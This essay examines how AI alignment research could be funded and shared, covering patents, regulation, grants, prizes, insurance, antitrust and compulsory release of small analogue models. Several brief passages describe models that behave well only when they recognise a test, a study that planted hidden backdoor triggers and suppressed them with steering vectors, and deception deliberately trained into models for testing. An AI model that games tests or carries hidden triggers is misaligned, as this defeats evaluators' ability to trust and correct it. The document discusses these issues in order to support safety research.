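Most studies of invention count patents, so they miss unpatented inventions. Moser, in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, reviews research that uses the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which listed inventions with or without patents. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, inventors had patented only 11 percent of the British exhibits and 15 percent of those that won prizes. Switzerland had no patent law, yet it sent 110 exhibits per million people, twice the average for the countries studied.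 Switzerland may have had other advantages, such as skilled craftsmen, but it evidently didn't need patents to be inventive.

Patent laws did seem to affect what people invented. A quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents were scientific instruments, compared with a seventh of those from other countries. Instrument makers could keep their methods secret, so they needed patents less. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing, another industry where secrecy worked, grew from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

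Chemists began to patent more when secrecy stopped protecting their inventions. In the middle of the nineteenth century, rivals had no reliable way to find out how a chemist had made a dye, and in 1876 only 5 percent of American chemical exhibits had patents. Advances in chemical analysis then made copying easier, and by 1893 the figure was 19 percent. Machines had always been easy to copy, and the share of machinery exhibits with patents stayed between 44 and 49 percent over the same period. Moser also found that chemical invention became much less geographically concentrated after chemists turned to patents, which suggests that publication helped the knowledge spread.

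Training methods today are about as easy to hide as dyes were in 1851, and industrial managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes. So even if strong patents on training methods were available, developers might not want them for profitable ones. They gain less by hiding an alignment method whose benefit customers can't notice, but a patent on such a method is also worth little unless somebody demands that benefit.

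Modern studies haven't settled how much patents add to total research. Budish, Roin and Williams (*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, 2015) proposed that the patent system may distort which projects firms choose, and noted that earlier studies had found remarkably little evidence that stronger patents lead firms to do more research. Patents may also do less harm than critics fear, since gene patents didn't noticeably hold back later research.

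### Research that pays off late

Budish and colleagues studied cancer drugs, where the length of a project is unusually easy to predict. A company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer. A trial can test this quickly in patients with advanced cancer, but it takes longer in patients with early cancer because most of them will live for years with or without the drug.

In one pair of prostate cancer trials, the trial for advanced disease took 3 years and the one for early disease took 18. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for it when they discover the drug. If a company had filed at the start of each trial, it would have had 17 years of patent protection left after the first trial and 2 after the second. A private company paid for the first trial and the National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for the second.

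The wider data show the same pattern. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, just over 6,000 for cancers that had not, and fewer than 500 on preventing cancer. To check whether early cancers simply offer fewer scientific opportunities, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers where regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), trials of leukaemia and lymphoma drugs routinely use white blood cell counts in this way. Among cancers with surrogate endpoints, longer survival was not associated with less research. Long trials also discouraged private funders more than public ones, which suggests that companies avoid slow projects more than society would want.

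Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life, worth about $89 billion, because of the longer delays. The estimate depends on blood cancers being a fair guide to what research on other cancers would have achieved. They also could not tell how much of the neglect came from the patent term and how much from managers who cared too little about distant profits. Starting the patent clock when a product goes on sale would fix only the part caused by the patent term.

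The limited length of patents probably does not hold back alignment research. If a company patented a method in 2026 for controlling systems that arrive in 2031, it would still have 15 years of protection left when they arrived. Trout describes start-ups that have to show rapid growth, which suggests that impatience could matter much more.

The result on surrogate endpoints is more useful. Companies researched early cancers when regulators let them prove a benefit without a long wait. A company can't wait for catastrophes to show that its alignment method prevents them, so it would need a test that regulators accept in advance, such as whether the method removes deception that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. A bad test would reward the wrong research. Doctors can compare white blood cell counts with how long patients lived, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to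 check an alignment test against.

### When regulation creates the buyers

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations damages lungs, lakes and forests. Scrubbers remove it from the exhaust gas, but they make electricity more expensive without making it any better. London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, and the American government began funding research on them in the 1950s. Yet *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that inventors filed no more than four American patents a year on sulphur control before 1970, when Congress required national air-quality standards. After that, they filed at least 76 a year.

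Taylor and colleagues compared yearly patenting with government actions. Laws and expected laws explained 39 percent of the variation in their broader set of patents and 64 percent in a narrower set starting in 1975. Public research spending explained only 4 percent of the variation in the broader set. The expectation of a law had some effect on its own. Patenting peaked in 1988, when industry experts expected Congress to tighten acid rain rules, although that attempt failed.

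These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Taylor and colleagues had to judge when inventors would be responding to each law, which made it easier to find a good fit. Public research may also have helped in ways that patent counts miss. The Environmental Protection Agency paid for a test facility that was key to the technology in use today, and for a regular conference. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that the conference was essential, mostly because of the informal conversations after the talks. Still, the jump after 1970 is hard to explain without the law, because 15 years of government-funded research had produced almost no patents.

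Much of the work came from companies that sold scrubbers to power stations. The number of these companies in the United States rose from 1 to 16 during the 1970s. This is encouraging for independent alignment companies, which could sell to every developer if a rule made developers need their products. Patents could help them, though the study doesn't show how much invention the rules would have produced without patents.

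The strictness of the rule also mattered. New standards in 1979 required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of their potential sulphur emissions. Cleaning the coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent, and patents on coal cleaning fell steeply. A safety standard for AI could steer research similarly. If reinforcement learning from human feedback were enough to pass, companies would mostly look for cheaper ways to do it.

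There is some evidence of this with scrubbers. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* used data from individual plants and found that the requirement to install scrubbers before 1990 led to inventions that made them cheaper to run. It found little evidence that those inventions removed more pollution, but patents from the 1990s, when plants could trade permits to pollute, did. Taylor and colleagues give the permits less credit, because the best new scrubbers already removed 95 percent of the sulphur by 1989. Both may be right, since scrubbers can improve through operating experience as well as patented inventions. Taylor and colleagues suggest revisiting standards about every five years so that inventors expect them to tighten, but AI standards would need revising much more often.

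### What American law lets a developer patent

American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas or natural phenomena. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* explains that a court first asks whether a patent is directed to one of these. If it is, the court looks for an "inventive concept" that turns the idea or phenomenon into something patentable.

In April 2025 the federal appeals court for patent cases applied this test to machine learning for the first time. Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. The court held that the patents merely applied generic techniques to a new setting. Recentive pointed out that its models were repeatedly trained on new data, but according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the court regarded this as part of machine learning. The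 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025 (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025). According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Declines Tackling Important Machine Learning Patent Case* (2025), patents in this area are at risk unless they disclose a specific improvement to the underlying technology or the learning algorithm.

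Some alignment research could meet that standard. A new training algorithm that makes models less likely to deceive would count as an improvement to machine learning, if the patent described it precisely enough. Using an existing algorithm to train a model to refuse requests about weapons probably would not.

The discovery that a network shows a particular internal signal when it cheats looks more like a natural phenomenon than an invention, though a specific device for detecting the signal might qualify for a patent. Theory about future systems will often be too abstract to patent, and nobody can patent the finding that an approach failed. Patent law therefore offers the least protection to much of the research that companies already have the least reason to fund.

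### Infringement inside a secret training run

A patent holder can enforce a patent only if it can find out who is using the method. A sewing machine maker can do this by buying a rival's machine and taking it apart. AI developers train their models in private, and many methods could produce a model that rarely deceives people, so a patent holder would struggle to tell whether a rival had used its method.

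In the earlier example, each rival would pay $8 million for a licence under the safety rule. Suppose a rival that uses the method without a licence has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. American courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, so it would owe $24 million if caught. Its expected payment is therefore $2.4 million, which gives it no financial reason to buy a licence. If all four rivals do the same, the inventor can expect only $21.6 million, including the $12 million from its own use, and again doesn't develop the method. With triple damages, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least a third to make the licence worthwhile. A lower chance could be enough if a court might order the rival to withdraw its model, which would cost it far more than $24 million.

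Secret infringement reduces the inventor's income but lets more developers use the method. The rivals in this example are safer than they would be if the inventor had kept the method secret. The infringement harms the next project, because an inventor that expects it will either keep its method secret or not do the research.

If developers had to show a regulator how they trained their models in order to pass a safety test, the same records could reveal that they had used a patented method. The rule that creates demand for alignment methods might then also make patents on them enforceable, provided that the regulator could share what it found with a court.

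Patents also apply only within national borders, so an American patent doesn't prevent a laboratory in Beijing from reading the published method and using it to train a model in China. That is a good reason to prefer secrecy for a capabilities finding. It matters less for an alignment finding, because a safer foreign model is part of the benefit, but the inventor still doesn't get paid for the foreign use.

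### Twenty years in a fast-moving field

A patent lasts much longer than most AI methods stay useful. If a method is out of date after 36 months, as in the earlier examples, the last 17 years of its patent are worthless. The first months may be worth little too, because an inventor generally can't sue until the patent is granted. With the average wait before 2001, such a method would be obsolete by the time its patent was granted. An inventor who gets a patent in nine months can protect the method for the other 27.

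An inventor can publish the method as soon as they file a patent application, but the patent system doesn't require this. A company that waited 18 months for the patent office to publish its application would keep the method from rivals for half of the method's useful life.

A long patent term does more harm when the method turns out to be fundamental. If every safe design for an advanced system depended on one patented method, the patent's owner could charge for the method, or refuse to license it, for most of two decades. In Gan's scenario, the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months. A right that lasted three years from the filing date would remove most of this risk and, in most cases, reduce the inventor's income only slightly.

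### What AI companies have patented and promised

OpenAI had a reputation for relying on trade secrets, but by August 2024 the American patent office had granted it nine patents, according to The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). OpenAI gave up part of the patent term to get some of them in only nine or ten months, which led The IPKat to speculate that it intended to enforce them or use them to bargain over licences. The patents show that OpenAI patents some of its work on language models, but not that it patents alignment methods.

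Google also holds an American patent on the attention-based network design that most language models use. Its researchers described the design in a 2017 paper, and rivals built their own models on it. This is some evidence that a patent on a basic method need not stop others from adopting it, at least when the owner doesn't try to collect royalties.

In October 2024 OpenAI pledged to "only use our patents defensively", a commitment that now appears in its *Our approach to patents* (2025). The pledge doesn't cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps others do so, or engages in activities that harm OpenAI or its users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) reports that attorneys saw the pledge as possible preparation for being sued, since OpenAI could still respond with claims of its own.

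Lawyers have been sceptical of OpenAI's patent pledge. Crouch (2024), a patent law blogger, compared it with Elon Musk's 2014 announcement that others could use Tesla's patents, and thought it might be more public relations than commitment. The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the exceptions are very broad. A rival that takes customers from OpenAI arguably harms it. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* adds that the pledge's legal force is unclear and that OpenAI can still enforce its trade secrets, copyright and contracts. The legal article *OpenAI’s patent pledge* notes that the pledge also has no clear time limits, which makes it harder for others to rely on.

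If OpenAI keeps the pledge, its patents will earn no fees from rivals the pledge covers, so licensing would not raise investment in alignment research, though most rivals could use the published methods for free. The exception for harm would work badly for an alignment patent, because a developer whose careless model injured OpenAI's users could lose the right to use a method that would make the model safer.

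### Paying the inventor and freeing the idea

The fee rewards the inventor but discourages adoption. Several arrangements try to keep the reward and remove the fee, or at least limit it.

In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents and release them. His model was the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, which the French government bought from its inventors in 1839 and made free to use. The difficulty is to know what to pay. Kremer's scheme works like this:

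1. The government holds an auction in which companies bid for the patent.
2. It offers the inventor the winning bid multiplied by a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners.
3. If the inventor accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention for free.
4. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

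Without the last step, bidders would have no reason to bid honestly, since they would never have to pay.

In the earlier example without a safety rule, the best single fee brought in $8 million, so a bidder might offer about that for the patent. Lucking and colleagues estimate that the social return to research is roughly four times the private return. If the government used four as its markup on the bid, it would pay the inventor $32 million. The inventor would also gain $12 million from using the method itself, for a total of $44 million against a cost of $30 million, and all five developers could use the method for free.

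The scheme works less well for methods that prevent rare disasters. If rivals would pay only $500,000 in total for such a method, the same markup produces an offer of $2 million. The government could use a much larger markup for alignment, but it would have to estimate the danger to set the figure, and the auction was supposed to avoid the need for such estimates. Bidders would also offer less for a patent if they expected rivals to infringe it in secret. An inventor could also ask a friendly company to overbid. An extra $10 million on the bid would raise the government's offer by $40 million, while the friend would pay only in the few cases that ended in a sale.

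A government can instead make the owner license the patent at a set fee, a policy called compulsory licensing. The United States seized German patents during the First World War and began licensing them to American firms in 1919. Moser reports that American invention in the affected areas of organic chemistry then rose by about 20 percent. German firms exposed to the policy patented 28 percent more afterwards, perhaps because they faced more competition, although some of the extra patents were of low value. This is evidence that compulsory licensing doesn't always discourage inventors. But the German firms lost their rights because of a war, and they had no reason to expect another every few years. An AI company that knew in advance it would have to license every alignment method cheaply might respond differently.

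In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents and license them as a bundle, which can end legal deadlocks. Moser (2012), in *Patent Laws and Innovation*, describes how lawsuits between the Wright and Curtiss companies had stopped American aircraft production by 1917. The government pushed them into a pool, and output rose from 83 planes in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918, though wartime demand must explain much of the increase.

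The effect of patent pools on new invention looks worse. In 1856 Singer and three other holders of sewing machine patents formed a pool that cut the licence fee from $25 a machine to $5 for members and $15 for others. Patenting fell and sewing speeds improved more slowly until the pool ended in 1877. Outside firms worked on an inferior design to avoid the fee. Patenting also fell after pools formed in 20 industries in the 1930s.

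A pool of alignment patents might avoid some of these problems if it charged outsiders the same as members, or nothing. It would still weaken the incentive to invent, because pools often require members to contribute their new patents, so each member can wait for the others to do the research. Members could reduce this free-riding by agreeing in advance how much each of them spends, as in the calculation with Tsoy's formulas.

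An owner can also let others use its patent for free. In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt, which holds both the chest and the hips. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt, and Volvo has long said that it let other carmakers use the patent without charge. That account reflects well on the company, but the design did become standard across the industry.

Volvo had already paid for the research when it opened the patent, so the case shows how a firm can spread a finding, not how to get one funded. Opening the patent was also easier for Volvo than a similar step would be for some AI companies. Buyers associate Volvo with safety, and a seat belt protects the people in the car that has it, so each carmaker had customers who could benefit. A rival has less reason to adopt an alignment method that mostly protects strangers, even if the method is free.

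Even seat belts needed rules. The United States did not require them in new cars until 1968, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them.

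## Paying for and sharing alignment research without exclusive rights

A patent rewards inventors by letting them charge users, which keeps some users away. Grants, prizes, compulsory spending and agreements among rivals can avoid this charge. Some of these increase research and others get more developers to use the results, but few do both.

### Grants

A grant pays researchers before anyone knows whether their idea will work, and they don't have to sell anything afterwards. Grants therefore suit theory, negative results and tests of dangerous capabilities, which have few customers.

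The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, opened a £15 million grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant was about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among its backers.

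OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and says it had no influence on the choice of projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explains that laboratories have the advantage in research that needs their strongest models and a lot of computing power, but not in much theoretical and exploratory work. That work would matter most if today's methods stopped working on more advanced systems.

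The fund is small next to private investment in safety companies. At the exchange rate of OpenAI's grant, £27 million is about $36 million, a quarter of what Goodfire raised in February 2026. The fund may also be a one-off, because although the February announcement mentioned a second round, UK AISI now thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It still expects to offer other academic grants. Philanthropists also fund this research directly. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research.

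Whether a grant leads to published findings depends on its terms. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to explain how they will share their findings and to submit a final report, but it doesn't make publication a condition of funding. Other funders in the coalition may set different terms from the institute's, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A university team will probably publish, because academics build careers on papers. But companies can also apply, and a start-up that hopes to sell its method has a reason to keep it secret. Requiring grantees to publish within six months, with exceptions for findings that help attackers, would put little burden on the funder.

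The grants are also short. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that the institute funds directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in general. Applicants asked how they could hire anyone in that time. Short grants suit experiments better than theory about systems that nobody has built, because that theory may take years to produce a result.

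Most of these projects are too new to have shown much, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Myers and Lanahan found that the American energy grants they studied led to three patents by others for every patent by a recipient. But public research on sulphur scrubbers achieved little until a law gave power stations a reason to install them. Grants can remedy a shortage of research, but they do little to get the results adopted if developers don't want them.

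### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

With a prize, the sponsor pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. The researchers have to raise the money up front and lose it if they fail. Arrow thought inventors already bear too much of this risk, and a prize adds to it. Large companies can afford to compete for a prize, but a four-person university group may not be able to.

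An advance purchase commitment pays for use as well as for success. In the 2000s pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in countries too poor to attract vaccine makers. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply a vaccine. The scheme worked like this:

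1. The donors specified what the vaccine had to do, including which strains it had to cover.
2. Each company signed up to supply a number of doses every year for ten years. The donors wanted 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a tenth of them could draw a tenth of the $1.5 billion.
3. On its early sales the company received $7 a dose, of which up to $3.50 was a top-up from the fund.
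4. When its share of the fund ran out, it had to sell the remaining doses for no more than $3.50.

GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million in top-up payments. The price ceiling kept the vaccine cheap enough for poor countries and their donors to keep buying it, and by the middle of the decade it was reaching tens of millions of children a year. This is good evidence that such a scheme can spread an invention. The evidence that it can produce one is much weaker, because both companies already had a suitable vaccine or were close to one, and the commitment paid for factories more than for research.

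The same design could in principle work for alignment. In the earlier example, a method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $12 million to its inventor, and the four rivals would pay between $1 million and $5 million each. Suppose a fund promises the inventor $5 million for every rival that adopts the method for free. The inventor can expect $32 million, including $20 million from the fund, so it does the research, and all five developers use the result. The fund pays nothing if the research fails.

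The hard part is writing the contract, because it would need a test that outsiders can run and the inventor cannot game. Doctors can measure whether a vaccine produces antibodies and count the doses that a country buys. For alignment, a target such as "the model deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations" would also reward a model that recognises the test and behaves well only then. Before paying for adoption, the fund would have to check what happens inside a rival's private training run. Pneumococcus changes slowly, but a test of this year's models may be useless for next year's, so the donors would have to revise the target while companies were working towards it.

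Sponsors can write precise targets for known faults such as sycophancy, but Anthropic's automated agents reduced such faults for roughly $1,000 each, plus the cost of chips, so a large prize would add little. Prizes might do more for discovering faults, because anyone can check a demonstration that a model deceives its users in some unusual situation, whereas no finite number of tests can prove that it never does.

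### Compulsory contributions

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to its superalignment team over four years. Nobody outside the company could check or enforce the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised amount.

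The pledge would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power even if the company had kept it. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its stock every year, the promised 20 units would have been 20 percent of the total in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth.

A law could require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. The required amount would grow with the budget, and inspectors would have a rule to enforce. The best-known figure is the third proposed by Bengio and colleagues. Such a minimum is hard to police because so much safety work also improves products. A company with a research budget of $100 million that spends $6 million on safety could report $33 million by reclassifying $27 million of work on hallucinations that it already does. A minimum also leaves companies free to keep every result secret. A regulator could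 count only published work, which would reward sharing as well as spending, though companies would then favour whatever is cheapest to publish.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes raising the money through insurance. A government would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Trout would prefer one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the developer that covers only the developer's risks, because the risk would stay inside the company.

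An insurer that covers several developers has a reason to pay for research that none of them would fund alone. Suppose five developers are each insured against a $10 billion loss, and a $50 million research project would cut each one's chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points. The project would save $20 million in expected claims per developer, so a developer acting alone would turn it down, as would five competing insurers with one client each. One insurer covering all five would save $100 million and fund it. That insurer would also want every client to use the result and could make this a condition of cover, so the arrangement could improve both funding and adoption.

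The insurer cares only about losses it has to pay, so if a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the cover stops at $10 billion, it ignores 99 percent of the harm. It also has no past catastrophes to base premiums on. Trout cites insurers in other industries that paid for safety research and enforced safety codes, but also critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. A monopoly would remove the pressure to undercut rivals but give one organisation a great deal of influence over which safety methods developers use. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form unless a government requires the cover.

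### Sharing among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell how often members use it or whether any member has changed a model as a result. The agreement's announced scope doesn't clearly include alignment methods, so a member could warn its rivals that a certain attack works on their models without sharing how it trained its own to resist.

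Rivals have also cooperated directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already on sale, so neither could warn the other about a fault before release. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

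Companies often mention antitrust law as an obstacle. American courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports, testing each other's models and building models together for safety tests would probably pass that test. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction of output. Conversations about safety could also stray into release dates and prices.

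Even a small legal risk can stop a useful project. Suppose two laboratories would each gain $10 million from pooling their safety tests, but each sees a 1 percent chance of losing an antitrust lawsuit over $500 million of damage. American courts triple antitrust damages, so each laboratory's expected cost is $15 million and the two don't pool the tests. If the law limited the award to the actual damage, the expected cost would be $5 million and they would go ahead.

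The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already offers that limit to joint research ventures that notify the government, and it requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason. Felstead would extend the Act to cover safety pauses, which its ban on output restrictions seems to exclude. He also supports the idea of an exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyber-attacks. Without new legislation, the antitrust agencies could issue guidelines, or a laboratory could ask the Department of Justice in advance for its view of a particular plan.

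The agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not published one when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. The old guidance would have helped little, since its safe harbor covered only groups with at most 20 percent of a market, or research facing at least three independent competitors.

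Officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said any laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its current talks.

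Senators tried to attach a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a version that would let companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate over whether existing law was enough.

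Agency guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The claim concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of safety methods. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections only partly cover agreements to slow down.

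Antitrust law is therefore a plausible reason why laboratories don't agree to pause, and perhaps why they don't pool research budgets. But it poorly explains why they keep alignment methods secret. A company that posts a method online on its own initiative has made no agreement, so the ban on anticompetitive agreements doesn't apply. If companies still keep such methods secret after Congress passes an exemption, the likelier causes would be commercial motives or the effort of writing the methods up.

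### Compulsory openness

Outside researchers can't study what they can't access, as OpenAI's account of independent research implies. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law under which any laboratory that releases a leading model would also have to release a small analogue, with between 0.5 and 5 percent as many weights. The laboratory would train the analogue on the same data and distil it from the larger model. One to three months after releasing the large model, it would publish the analogue's weights under an open licence, along with a general description of the data and scripts or documents that let others repeat the process.

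Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analogue with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, of which $70,053 is for training from scratch. That is about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a leading model. The estimate includes computing and hosting but not staff.

The proposal depends on findings from small models also applying to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models. In the smallest, with half a billion parameters, they found a steering vector, a pattern that suppresses the behaviour when added to the model's internal signals. They translated the pattern for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. Another team transferred steering vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8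 billion.

The largest of these jumps is a factor of 8, while the proposal would need findings to hold across a factor of 20 to 200. The evidence also covers only faults that a small model can have. Studying a model too weak to notice that it is being tested reveals little about models that behave differently when they notice. Analogues could still make outside research on everyday faults much more relevant, and the developer could use whatever the outsiders publish.

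The proposal would increase the supply of research but do less to reduce secrecy. Laboratories could still keep their training techniques secret, so outsiders might see a secret alignment method only through its effect on the analogue. Because distillation passes on some of the large model's abilities, Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release. Any ability the check missed would be permanently public.

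Existing laws require developers to disclose risks and incidents, but do not require them to describe their safety methods in enough detail to copy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A rival can learn from such documents that a company tests for deception, but usually cannot learn how to train a model that deceives less.

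The American proposals from 2026 follow the same pattern. Both parties support bills that would make developers adopt a risk framework, but the bills' scope and timing are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another bill, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report their security measures and, within 72 hours, any incident that poses an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*). Those reports would go to the Defense Department, so rival developers would learn nothing from them.

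Incident reports could still help alignment research if they included the test that exposed the fault, because rivals' automated agents would need it before they could look for a fix. If publishing the test would help attackers, a regulator could share it only with other developers until they had fixed their models.

### Public methods that nobody uses

A method can be free and public and still go unused because of its alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of using it. In the earlier example of a cost-saving method, three laboratories each sell 100 units at a price of 12 and a cost of 10, so each earns 200. If a published alignment method added 1 to the cost of every unit, a laboratory that adopted it alone would lose half its profit, because customers who couldn't see the benefit wouldn't pay more. None of the three therefore adopts it.

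If a law required all three to use the method, each could raise its price to 13 without losing customers to the others. Buyers would pay 300 more in total, money that would be well spent if the method prevented a disaster but wasted if it didn't work. Laboratories abroad could ignore the law and charge less.

Researchers can also lower the tax. If another project cut the extra cost from 1 to 0.1, a laboratory that adopted the method alone would lose only 10 of its 200 profit, and a modest fear of accidents might be enough to persuade it to do so. Making a known method cheaper looks like engineering, so few academics would choose such a project, and grant-makers may need to ask for it explicitly.

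The tax can differ greatly between developers. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. A method that needs a strong model to supervise a weaker one costs the leading laboratory little, because it already has the strong model. A laboratory a year behind might have to rent one from a rival or go without the method.
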